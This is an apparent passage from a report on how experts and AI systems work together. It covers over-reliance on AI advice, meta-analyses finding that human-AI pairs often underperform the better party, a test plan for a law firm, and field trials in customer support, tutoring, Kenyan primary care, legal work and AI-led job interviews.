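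Confidence figures can still help a hospital decide which cases to send to whom. But to reduce over-reliance on the AI, they need at least an explanation of what they add to what the expert has already seen.

Explanations have a mixed record too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of AI advice for physicians reading radiology cases. Physicians who got the AI's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and those who got a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but either difference could be due to chance. The format mattered a good deal overall, so "add an explanation" is too vague to be useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes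 increase trust in wrong answers.

This makes sense if explanations work mainly by being plausible. A model can usually produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, much as GPT-4 did for the wrong brand. Goh and colleagues suggest a more useful explanation, in which the AI points out the findings that don't fit its diagnosis. That would give the physician a place to start checking, though their trial didn't test it.

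### Judging first

An expert who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's will notice if she switches to it. The trial by Everett and colleagues is the most direct test of this approach. Physicians who judged first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percent.

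The most likely reason is that people who have written down an answer tend to defend it. With an AI this accurate, sticking to one's own answer is usually a mistake, so judging first may have increased under-reliance. The physicians still improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and made them worse in 12.

People expect judging first to protect experts against the AI's errors. Everett's trial could hardly have shown this benefit, because the AI made few errors and the researchers planted none. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it, and found no sign that the order affected accuracy. So judging first is unproven as a cure for over-reliance. The case for using it to measure over-reliance is stronger, because it produces the record needed to calculate both reliance rates.

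Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. But the AI received the case and the physician's answer in the same message, and the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it. Software can prevent this by getting the AI's answer before sending it the physician's.

### Showing the AI's output only for some cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI should handle a case at each level of AI confidence, given the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

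Of all the remedies, withholding advice when the AI is unsure has the best evidence for reducing over-reliance rather than just use. Radiologists lose nothing by not seeing this advice, because it made their performance worse. But this result was calculated from an experiment, and a hospital that tried the approach might get a different one. Radiologists would soon work out that a blank space means the AI was unsure, and some would start to treat it as a warning.

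The arrangement also depends on the AI recognizing when its answer may be wrong. It would not have helped the consultants if GPT-4 was confident in a wrong answer about the brand.

### Training

All the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of instruction, including how to recognise the AI's mistakes, and those who then used GPT-4o did far better than those who didn't. The trial shows that access to AI helped trained physicians. Because both groups took the course, it can't show whether the training helped, though people often cite it as evidence for training. The Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score than the American physicians, so they had more room to improve.

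*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a harder test. All 44 physicians in this trial, also in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for physicians who saw the unaltered advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points.

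The course didn't prevent the damage, and without an untrained group, nobody can say whether the damage would have been greater without the course. The introduction to prompting may even have made the consultants do worse, although the gap between 70.6 and 60 percent is just within what chance could produce. Teaching people to get more out of a tool is likely to make them use it more, whether the tool is right or wrong.

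The radiologists in Agarwal's study were instructed differently. They saw the AI's accuracy figures and 50 X-rays with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test, yet they still combined the evidence badly. A more promising approach would be to have them decide a few hundred cases with the AI's advice and learn the right answer after each, so they could see which of their overrides were justified.

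### Making answers quick to verify

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. This is an association, not a trial of better design, but the reasoning behind it is strong. A quick check confirms right answers and exposes wrong ones, so unlike a general warning, it can reduce over-reliance without reducing use.

If the law firm's AI gives only "refuse" or "accept", the lawyer may need 20 minutes to settle each disagreement, or about 73 hours for all 220, and she will be tempted to guess. If it highlights the clause and shows the client's policy beside it, she may need two minutes for each, or a little over seven hours in total.

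Links to sources don't show what the AI left out. Every figure GPT-4 cited from the spreadsheet could have been correct, and a consultant who checked them all would have wrongly trusted its recommendation. To catch an omission, she needs to see what the AI didn't use, for example in a list of the interview passages that count against its recommendation.

### Signs of trouble in everyday work

Outside an experiment, a firm seldom knows the right answer for every case, but its records can still show that something is wrong.

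One sign is that the expert is no more likely to override the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. The lawyer in the table overruled the AI 40 times and was right 25 times. If she had picked 40 of the 220 disagreements at random, she would have been right about 15 times, and the pair would have done worse than the AI alone. To find out whether her overrides are better than random, the firm can have a second lawyer settle a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

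Hospital records suggest that radiologists differ widely in how readily they accept an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Unless the two groups had very different patients, at least one was misjudging the AI.

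The overall share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. The death rate didn't change, which is reassuring, but it isn't sensitive enough to detect a modest rise in missed or falsely diagnosed clots.

Near-total acceptance is easier to interpret if the firm knows roughly how accurate the AI is. The lawyer ends up agreeing with the AI on 960 of the 1,000 contracts, but the AI is right about only 900. She must therefore have accepted at least 60 wrong answers, and the firm can work this out without knowing which ones. The true number is 75. Agreement alone is not evidence of quality. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians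 chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84 percent of the time. They had seen the list before they chose, so the figure can't show how often either the clinicians or the AI were right.

The third sign is a review too short for the expert to have read the work. A forty-page brief has perhaps 12,000 words, which take about 48 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. If the log shows that a lawyer approved the brief within five minutes of opening it, she can't have read it, whatever the firm's policy on human review. For work that takes less reading, the firm needs a baseline for review time. Agarwal's radiologists spent nearly three minutes on an average patient, so a run of approvals after ten seconds each would be worth checking.

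Speed alone proves little, since the consultants worked faster with AI both on the shoe project, where it helped them, and on the brand case, where it didn't. The firm should use the quick approvals to choose which files a second lawyer rereads.

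## Testing whether expert and AI together beat either alone

The firm has to run a test with three conditions: the lawyer alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Everyday records can't show how many contracts each would have got right without the other.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Together against the expert alone | Should the firm give its lawyers the tool? |
| Together against the AI alone | Does the lawyer's work improve the result? |
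| Expert alone against the AI alone | Who should do the task if only one of them does it? |

Comparing an expert who uses AI with the same expert working alone measures how much the AI helps. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the expert and AI together must also outperform the AI alone. A firm that tests only lawyers with and without the tool may find a large gain and never learn that the AI would have done better without them.

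### Measuring the difference

Researchers need a common scale to combine results from an experiment that counts correct diagnoses and one that grades essays. One such scale, *Hedges' g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a slight correction because the result tends to be exaggerated in small samples.

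Suppose lawyers score 70 out of 100 alone, the AI scores 80, and lawyers using the AI score 77, with a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the correction,

$$\text{gain over the expert}=\frac{77-70}{10}=0.7\qquad\text{synergy}=\frac{77-80}{10}=-0.3$$

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.7 means the average lawyer with the AI outscores about 76 percent of lawyers without it.

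Hedges' g can mislead anyone making a practical decision. If the lawyers' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same seven-point gain would give a g of 1.4, though clients would benefit no more from it. The measure is useful for comparing studies, but a firm should judge its own test in correct answers and hours.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many experiments. It included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and will update itself as new studies appear.

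| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Gain over people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

In both sets of studies, people did better with AI than without it, but the human-AI pair did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The two sets hardly overlap, so this is a real replication. The newer studies also weaken one hopeful sign in the earlier data, where average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. They don't continue that trend, though they cover a different kind of AI.

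The two averages in *AutoAnalysis*, 0.53 and 0.35, come from different groups of experiments, so adding them does not show that AI alone beats people by 0.88. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 percent, came with a score for the AI alone.

### A review run by AI agents

A conventional meta-analysis takes so much work that researchers seldom update it. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their criteria and main analyses in advance, then had AI agents do most of the work:

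1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. From each paper that qualified, an agent followed the citations in both directions, which eventually produced 15,495 records.
3. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.
4. A reviewing agent looked for the full papers and accepted 420.
5. An agent extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants, along with details such as the type of task.

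OpenAI models did this work, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audited it by rechecking 30 papers at each stage. The agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions. All the full-text disagreements involved papers the agent couldn't obtain. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a "sanity check". Even with no errors in 30 papers, up to about 10 percent of all the papers could contain one. Models from different companies may also misread the same confusing table in the same way. So the audit makes gross failure unlikely but doesn't show how accurate the extraction is.

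### When the combination does better

Both analyses looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. In the 2024 data, the most important was which party was stronger alone:

| | Gain over people alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People stronger alone | 0.39 | 0.39 |

(The figures in the second row are equal because people alone are the better party there, so both comparisons have the same baseline.)

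*AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people alone where the AI was stronger. A buyer who measures only the gain over the expert will therefore rate a tool highest when the expert adds least to it.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one set of experiments. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI.

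Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi reach a similar view in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), based on a formal model and seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are. If this is right, buying a better model can raise accuracy while making the expert's review less useful.

Synergy also depended on the type of task. In 2024, it averaged −0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between these averages is probably not due to chance, although the 0.19 itself could be. In the newer data, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions and did about as well as them on creative tasks.

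In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with both larger gains and better synergy. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that divided the work this way. In one, physical therapists corrected particular parts of an AI's analysis of a patient before the AI made the final assessment. That assessment was 93 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves.

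The 2024 analysis found no detectable effect from explanations, but in the newer studies people gained more when the AI explained its answer. *AutoAnalysis* reports no matching improvement in synergy. This may be because people follow a stronger AI more often when it explains its answers, which would raise their scores without helping them catch its mistakes.

All of these patterns are exploratory. Division of labour wasn't randomly assigned, and the experiments that used it may also have recruited more skilled people or used better software. The researchers tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. The link between divided work and synergy has a p-value of 0.031, meaning chance alone would produce a link at least as strong about three times in 100. One such result is unsurprising among a dozen or more tests. It is a good reason to try dividing the work, but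 the firm still has to test whether doing so helps.

### What the averages leave out

Results varied widely. In *AutoAnalysis*, about 93 percent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Given the spread reported in the 2024 paper, the expert and AI together would beat either alone in roughly four settings out of ten, if the true effects follow a bell curve. A negative average is therefore a reason to test the combination rather than reject it.

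Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Using a standard method, the researchers estimated that no studies were missing, but the average gain of 0.53 may still be somewhat too high. The synergy figure shows less sign of this problem. But it is based on only 54 experiments, and it shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 when the researchers removed eight outliers. Researchers can test AI alone only on tasks it can finish alone, so the figure is also of little use for judging work that a person and an AI pass back and forth for days.

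Much of the evidence also concerns old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in thousands of published evaluations with the best ones available when the tests were run. The median gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing. The gap was only a third as large in papers that gave their test dates, so the estimate depends partly on how Gringras and Salahshoor filled in missing dates. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average delay between a model's release and the publication of a study on it at about eighteen months by mid-2026, up from four in early 2023. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so updating it frequently can't remove that delay.

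*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends revising only the claims that depend on current models. The score for AI alone goes out of date first. An unaided lawyer's skill at reading contracts changes much more slowly, and the way people weigh advice probably does too. If AI keeps getting stronger relative to experts, the 2024 pattern suggests larger gains over the expert alone but worse synergy. However, that pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a firm upgrades its model.

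Most experiments are also too short to measure what happens to people's skills over the years.

### Is synergy the right standard?

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the gain over the expert alone is a useful measure where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. But a hospital should still test the AI alone, even if the law requires a doctor to decide. If the AI scores 90 percent and doctors using it score 80, the hospital has a reason to change how doctors use it, and legislators can see how much performance is lost under the rule.

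Comparing the expert and AI together with each alone is also necessary when the objection is that AI can't be held responsible. A hospital can decide that having a named doctor answer for each diagnosis is worth some loss of accuracy, but it needs the comparison to know how much accuracy it would lose.

When failures are rare but severe, it may be better to change the score than to give up on synergy. Suppose the AI alone gets 950 of 1,000 contracts right, while the AI and a lawyer together get 940. Four of the AI's 50 errors are disasters that cost a client £500,000 each, compared with only one of the pair's 60. If an ordinary error costs £2,000, the AI's errors cost about £2.1 million in total and the pair's about £620,000. The pair shows no synergy when scored on accuracy but a lot when scored on cost, unless the lawyer's time costs more than the roughly £1.5 million she saves.

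Synergy can also be too low a bar. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a bad expert and a bad AI can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the combination does worse. And the usual definition ignores what the improvement costs, so they propose subtracting it:

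$$\text{net gain}=\text{gain over the better party}-\lambda\times\text{cost}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the improvement that the firm expects from each unit of cost. In the earlier contract example, the lawyer and the AI together got 910 contracts right, and the AI alone got 900. If the lawyer spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 contracts and another two on each of the 220 disagreements, she worked about 174 hours for ten extra correct answers. Working together is worthwhile only if each extra correct answer is worth more than about 17 hours of her time.

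Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who uses software to compare recorded voices. She and the software usually agree, so combining their judgments improves accuracy only slightly, but she has to document every extra round of checking well enough to defend it in court, which may delay trials. The laboratory is better off using the software only under conditions where it has proved reliable and having colleagues review the work. For such reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

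This seems right for regulators, who can't know every workplace's costs. But a firm that drops the comparison with AI alone loses its only direct evidence that the expert improves the result.

### Evaluating people and AI jointly

Developers mostly test AI on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems that a model solves without human help. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that this steers development towards replacing people. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. (In Greek myth, a centaur is half human and half horse.)

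Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Centaur Benchmarks* explains how such a test would work. Its designers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They also set limits on computing, $K$, and on minutes of human time, $L$. The score is then a function of both:

$$Y=f(K,L)$$

The proposal includes all three conditions, with $f(0,L)$ as the human-only score, $f(K,0)$ as the AI-only score and $f(K,L)$ as the joint score. It also measures how much each extra minute of the person's time adds to the joint score. If a contract review scores 80 with the AI alone, 86 with ten minutes of a lawyer's time and 87 with thirty, the firm should probably pay for the first ten minutes but not the other twenty.

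Testing experts and AI together costs more than running a benchmark, which can finish overnight, because a study has to recruit and pay people and often needs ethical approval. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem by proposing three tiers: cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests with simulated users, and finally tests with real people when a system is close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably show too little bias and fatigue, two of the things a joint test most needs to measure.

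Better joint tests could plausibly lead developers to build better assistants, but there is little evidence yet. Stanford's centaur evaluations are still in preparation. Benchmarks for developers test AI without a person, and more than 90 percent of the results in *AutoAnalysis* lack a comparison with AI working alone.

### A test plan for one deployment

Suppose the law firm wants to decide whether its lawyers should use an AI system for contract review. It selects 400 past contracts for which senior lawyers have agreed on the right answers and which the AI's developer is unlikely to have used in training. Ten lawyers who didn't work on these contracts take part.

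**Comparison groups.** One lawyer reads each contract without AI and a different lawyer reads it with AI, in an order the firm sets at random. Each lawyer reads 40 contracts each way. The AI also reviews all 400 alone, using the best instructions the firm can write, because a careless prompt would make the lawyers look more useful than they are. This gives the firm three answers for every contract and takes about 133 hours of the lawyers' time if each reading takes ten minutes.

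*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such a test can go wrong. Lawyers in the group without AI may consult a chatbot anyway, so the firm has to block or record that use. The supplier may update the model during the test, so the firm should use one version throughout and record it, along with the instructions and settings.

The firm records correct answers, severe errors and total time, including any time spent correcting the AI. If each group reviewed different contracts, the firm would need about 200 per group to reliably detect a rise in correct answers from 80 to 90 percent, and almost 1,800 to detect a rise from 87 to 90. Using the same contracts in every group makes the test more sensitive, but a three-point difference on 400 contracts could still easily be due to chance.

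Severe errors are harder to measure because they are rare. The firm can include 100 contracts with a dangerous clause, far more than lawyers would normally see, and give those contracts less weight when it calculates overall accuracy. Even if the lawyers with AI miss none of the 100, their true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent.

**Decision.** The partners agree beforehand on how they will act on the results:

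| Result | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Together is best, by enough to justify the time | Gives lawyers the tool |
| AI alone is at least as good, with no more severe errors | Lets the AI do this task, if the law and clients allow it |
| AI alone is more accurate but makes more severe errors | Has lawyers review the types of contract where those errors occur, then tests that arrangement |
| Lawyers alone are best | Waits for a better model or changes how lawyers use this one |

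The firm schedules a repeat test before the first one starts, perhaps for six months later, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. It first runs the new model alone on the old contracts and on 100 recent ones, since this is the cheapest part of the test. If accuracy changes by more than three points, or the model misses a dangerous clause that the old one caught, the lawyers repeat the test with the new AI. The firm can reuse the results for lawyers alone for longer, so the repeat takes only half as many lawyer hours.

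## Introducing AI into a working organisation

Suppose the test results favour the tool and the partners decide to adopt it. Lawyers only had to read contracts in the test, but in the office they also wait for the client's comments, send the contract to a partner for approval and sometimes get it back. The firm can fit the AI into that sequence or change the sequence to suit the AI.

Fitting AI into the existing workflow is easier than changing the workflow, but it may save less time than a test of the tool suggested. If a contract takes ten hours of work and review accounts for four of them, halving the review time saves 20 percent. And if a firm's lawyers can now review 40 contracts a week but the partner can approve only 25, the backlog grows by 15 a week. The firm could instead let lawyers approve standard contracts themselves. That might save far more time, but it removes a check that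 the firm presumably introduced for a reason.

### Suggestions during a conversation

Most field trials have tested AI that fits into existing work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a business-software company. An AI system followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who didn't have it yet. Staff with the AI resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

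Most of the gain went to less experienced staff. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the AI had learned from the company's own chats, especially those of its best performers. Its suggestions therefore showed newcomers how their best colleagues worked, but gave those colleagues little they didn't already do. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review that covers an earlier version of the study, reports that staff turnover also fell.

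In an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI help can improve conversations with customers without resolving more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. A company that measured only how pleasant the chats were would have overrated the tool. It seems sensible to let top performers turn suggestions off.

Tutor CoPilot helps online tutors in a similar way. When a pupil makes a mistake in maths, the tutor can click a button to see several possible replies, based on how experienced teachers respond, and then edit one or ask for others. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in a 2024 randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and for pupils of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked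 more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, whereas a tool that only supplied correct answers might have encouraged the opposite.

### An error checker in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's first AI assistant, introduced in 2024, also had to be activated with a click, and clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Clinicians who have overlooked a diagnosis don't know they need to ask for help, whereas tutors can usually tell when a pupil is stuck.

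In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version, AI Consult, that checks every visit in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what she has written. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, though the decision is still hers.

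Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinicians could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the rule. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert appeared.

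Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians. At first, they left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as their colleagues, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system was often too slow to help, so engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told all the clinicians with the tool how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20 percent, while the other group's stayed at 40.

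After this active rollout began, independent physicians who rated the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which funded the study.

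The rate of unresolved alerts helps identify clinicians who don't read their alerts, but it is risky as a target because a clinician can improve her ranking by following every alert, including the wrong ones.

### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a second randomised study by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult made patients better off.

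| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with peers | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | Fewer errors | No significant difference |

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinician did not. But the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

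Experts who reviewed a sample of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had AI Consult. But in both studies, the reviewers had to rely on what the clinicians wrote. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve those ratings even if patients receive the same treatment.

The effect may also have been small because clinicians often did not follow the advice fully. Experts considered 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red-alert messages safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20 percent in full and another 57 percent in part. Another possible reason is that the trial began four days after the rollout study ended. If some of the earlier users were in the comparison group, they may have kept good habits they had learned from the tool. In the rollout study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert in the first place had fallen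 from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with AI Consult.

Even a small benefit could be worth paying for. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, so if it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8, not counting staff and software. The trial was too small to settle whether there is such a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

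### Law students with two kinds of AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic legal assignments and randomly assigned them to use no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Both AI systems improved the quality of work on most assignments. Productivity rose in five of the six, by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview.

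The lookup made an important difference. Students who used o1-preview produced more invented facts and cases than those without AI, while students who used Vincent produced about as many as those without AI. Newer models may invent less, but a firm should still count the time spent checking for inventions. Suppose a trainee whose time costs £100 an hour saves an hour on a memo, and a partner at £300 an hour then spends an extra half hour checking its citations. The firm saves £100 of the trainee's time but spends £150 of the partner's, a net loss of £50.

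### AI-led job interviews

In all these trials, the AI helped people with tasks they still did themselves. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied AI that took over a whole task. A recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then assessed every interview and the applicant's score on a standard test, and decided whom to hire.

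Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to worse hiring. In absolute terms, offers rose modestly, from 8.7 to 9.7 per 100 applicants. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78 percent of those with a choice picked the AI.

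The AI interviews brought out more of the information that recruiters needed. Recruiters could use it because they had a record of each interview and a separate test score, and they gave the test score more weight after an AI interview. The arrangement therefore automated the interviews and augmented the work of the recruiters who made the decisions.

The result may not apply to choosing a new law partner. Customer-service interviews cover similar topics each time, and the company conducts thousands of them. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against always keeping a person involved in every step.

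### Reorganising roles

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies, describes three patterns of adoption. The examples below come from summaries in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Neely, Faisal, 2026) and the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026).

| Pattern | What changes | Example that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down automation | Managers choose a process to automate | An agent checks documents against approval rules, and the company cuts its planned hiring of reviewers by over 90 percent |
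| Bottom-up experimentation | Staff find their own uses | A quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience builds software to monitor filtration |
| Reorganising around AI | Managers redraw people's roles | One employee handles a whole workflow, while others move to work such as reviewing code |

Automation led by management can make staff fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance. Faisal reports that it can also provoke resistance from the experts whose knowledge the new workflow needs. Experimentation by staff has different problems. One enthusiast sent the IT team seven pages of AI-generated instructions, which took seconds to produce and much longer to understand. At a large law firm, the head of operations planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost.

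Anthropic's interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. This is plausible because faster work can create a bottleneck at review, as when contracts pile up on a partner's desk. If programmers write code three times as fast, the company gains little until more people can review it. Moving staff to these bottlenecks solves the problem for a while. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a description of the aim as moving people towards tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish". If AI becomes able to do those tasks, the company may have to redraw the same jobs a year later.

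The interviews are weaker evidence than the trials. All 58 companies are Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Managers who have just reorganised a department also have a reason to say it was worthwhile. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on more than fifty companies, and its researchers had no AI product to sell. They found companies using AI to clear tedious bottlenecks and to combine what several specialists might say so that one person could take on a project. The second use resembles the broader roles Anthropic describes, but it doesn't show that those roles are the most valuable use of AI.

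In most cases, the evidence favours fitting AI into the existing workflow first. The gains from this approach are better documented, and the firm can easily reverse the change. The firm also learns where work piles up, which it needs to know before redesigning the workflow. The main exception is a task that AI can do from start to finish, leaving a record that a person can use to make the decision, as in the job interviews. For such tasks, a firm can reasonably start with a new workflow and test it against the old one.

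### What a redesigned workflow has to keep

If the law firm does let its lawyers approve standard contracts, it needs to know what the partner's approval was for. She may have been catching mistakes, teaching the lawyers, or making sure that someone answered for the result. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, set six conditions for judging a whole workflow instead of a single task:

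| Condition | Question for the firm |
|---|---|
| Durable net value | Is there still a gain after counting checks, rework and recovery from errors? |
| Meaningful human control | Do reviewers have the skill, time, information and authority to overrule the AI, and can work continue without it? |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Does everyone know who decides, who handles unusual cases and who corrects errors? |
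| Deepening learning | Do lawyers still develop judgement? |
| Career pathways | Can beginners still enter and advance? |
| Job purpose | Does the AI leave people work they find worthwhile? |

A firm can check the first three at launch and in regular reviews, but it has to observe the others repeatedly over a longer period to judge them. Learning and careers also affect control, because today's juniors will eventually be the reviewers, and companies are hiring fewer juniors.

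Wu and colleagues suggest delegating more to AI when a qualified person can easily check the output, when mistakes are reversible, and when little depends on the result. Sorting incoming contracts meets all three conditions, since a lawyer who sees a misfiled contract can move it, but deciding which risks a client should accept does not.

The main example is a social survey with an AI interviewer. Researchers decide what the survey is about, write the first questions and interpret the results. The AI can rephrase questions and ask follow-ups within approved limits, and the researchers keep a record of what it asked. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether people's answers had changed or only the questions had.

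The framework came out of a workshop, and nobody has yet shown that workflows meeting the six conditions do better. Its standard for "genuine" augmentation is also very strict. A tool that helped a lawyer catch twice as many dangerous clauses would not qualify if it made her job duller. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to measure than as a definition.

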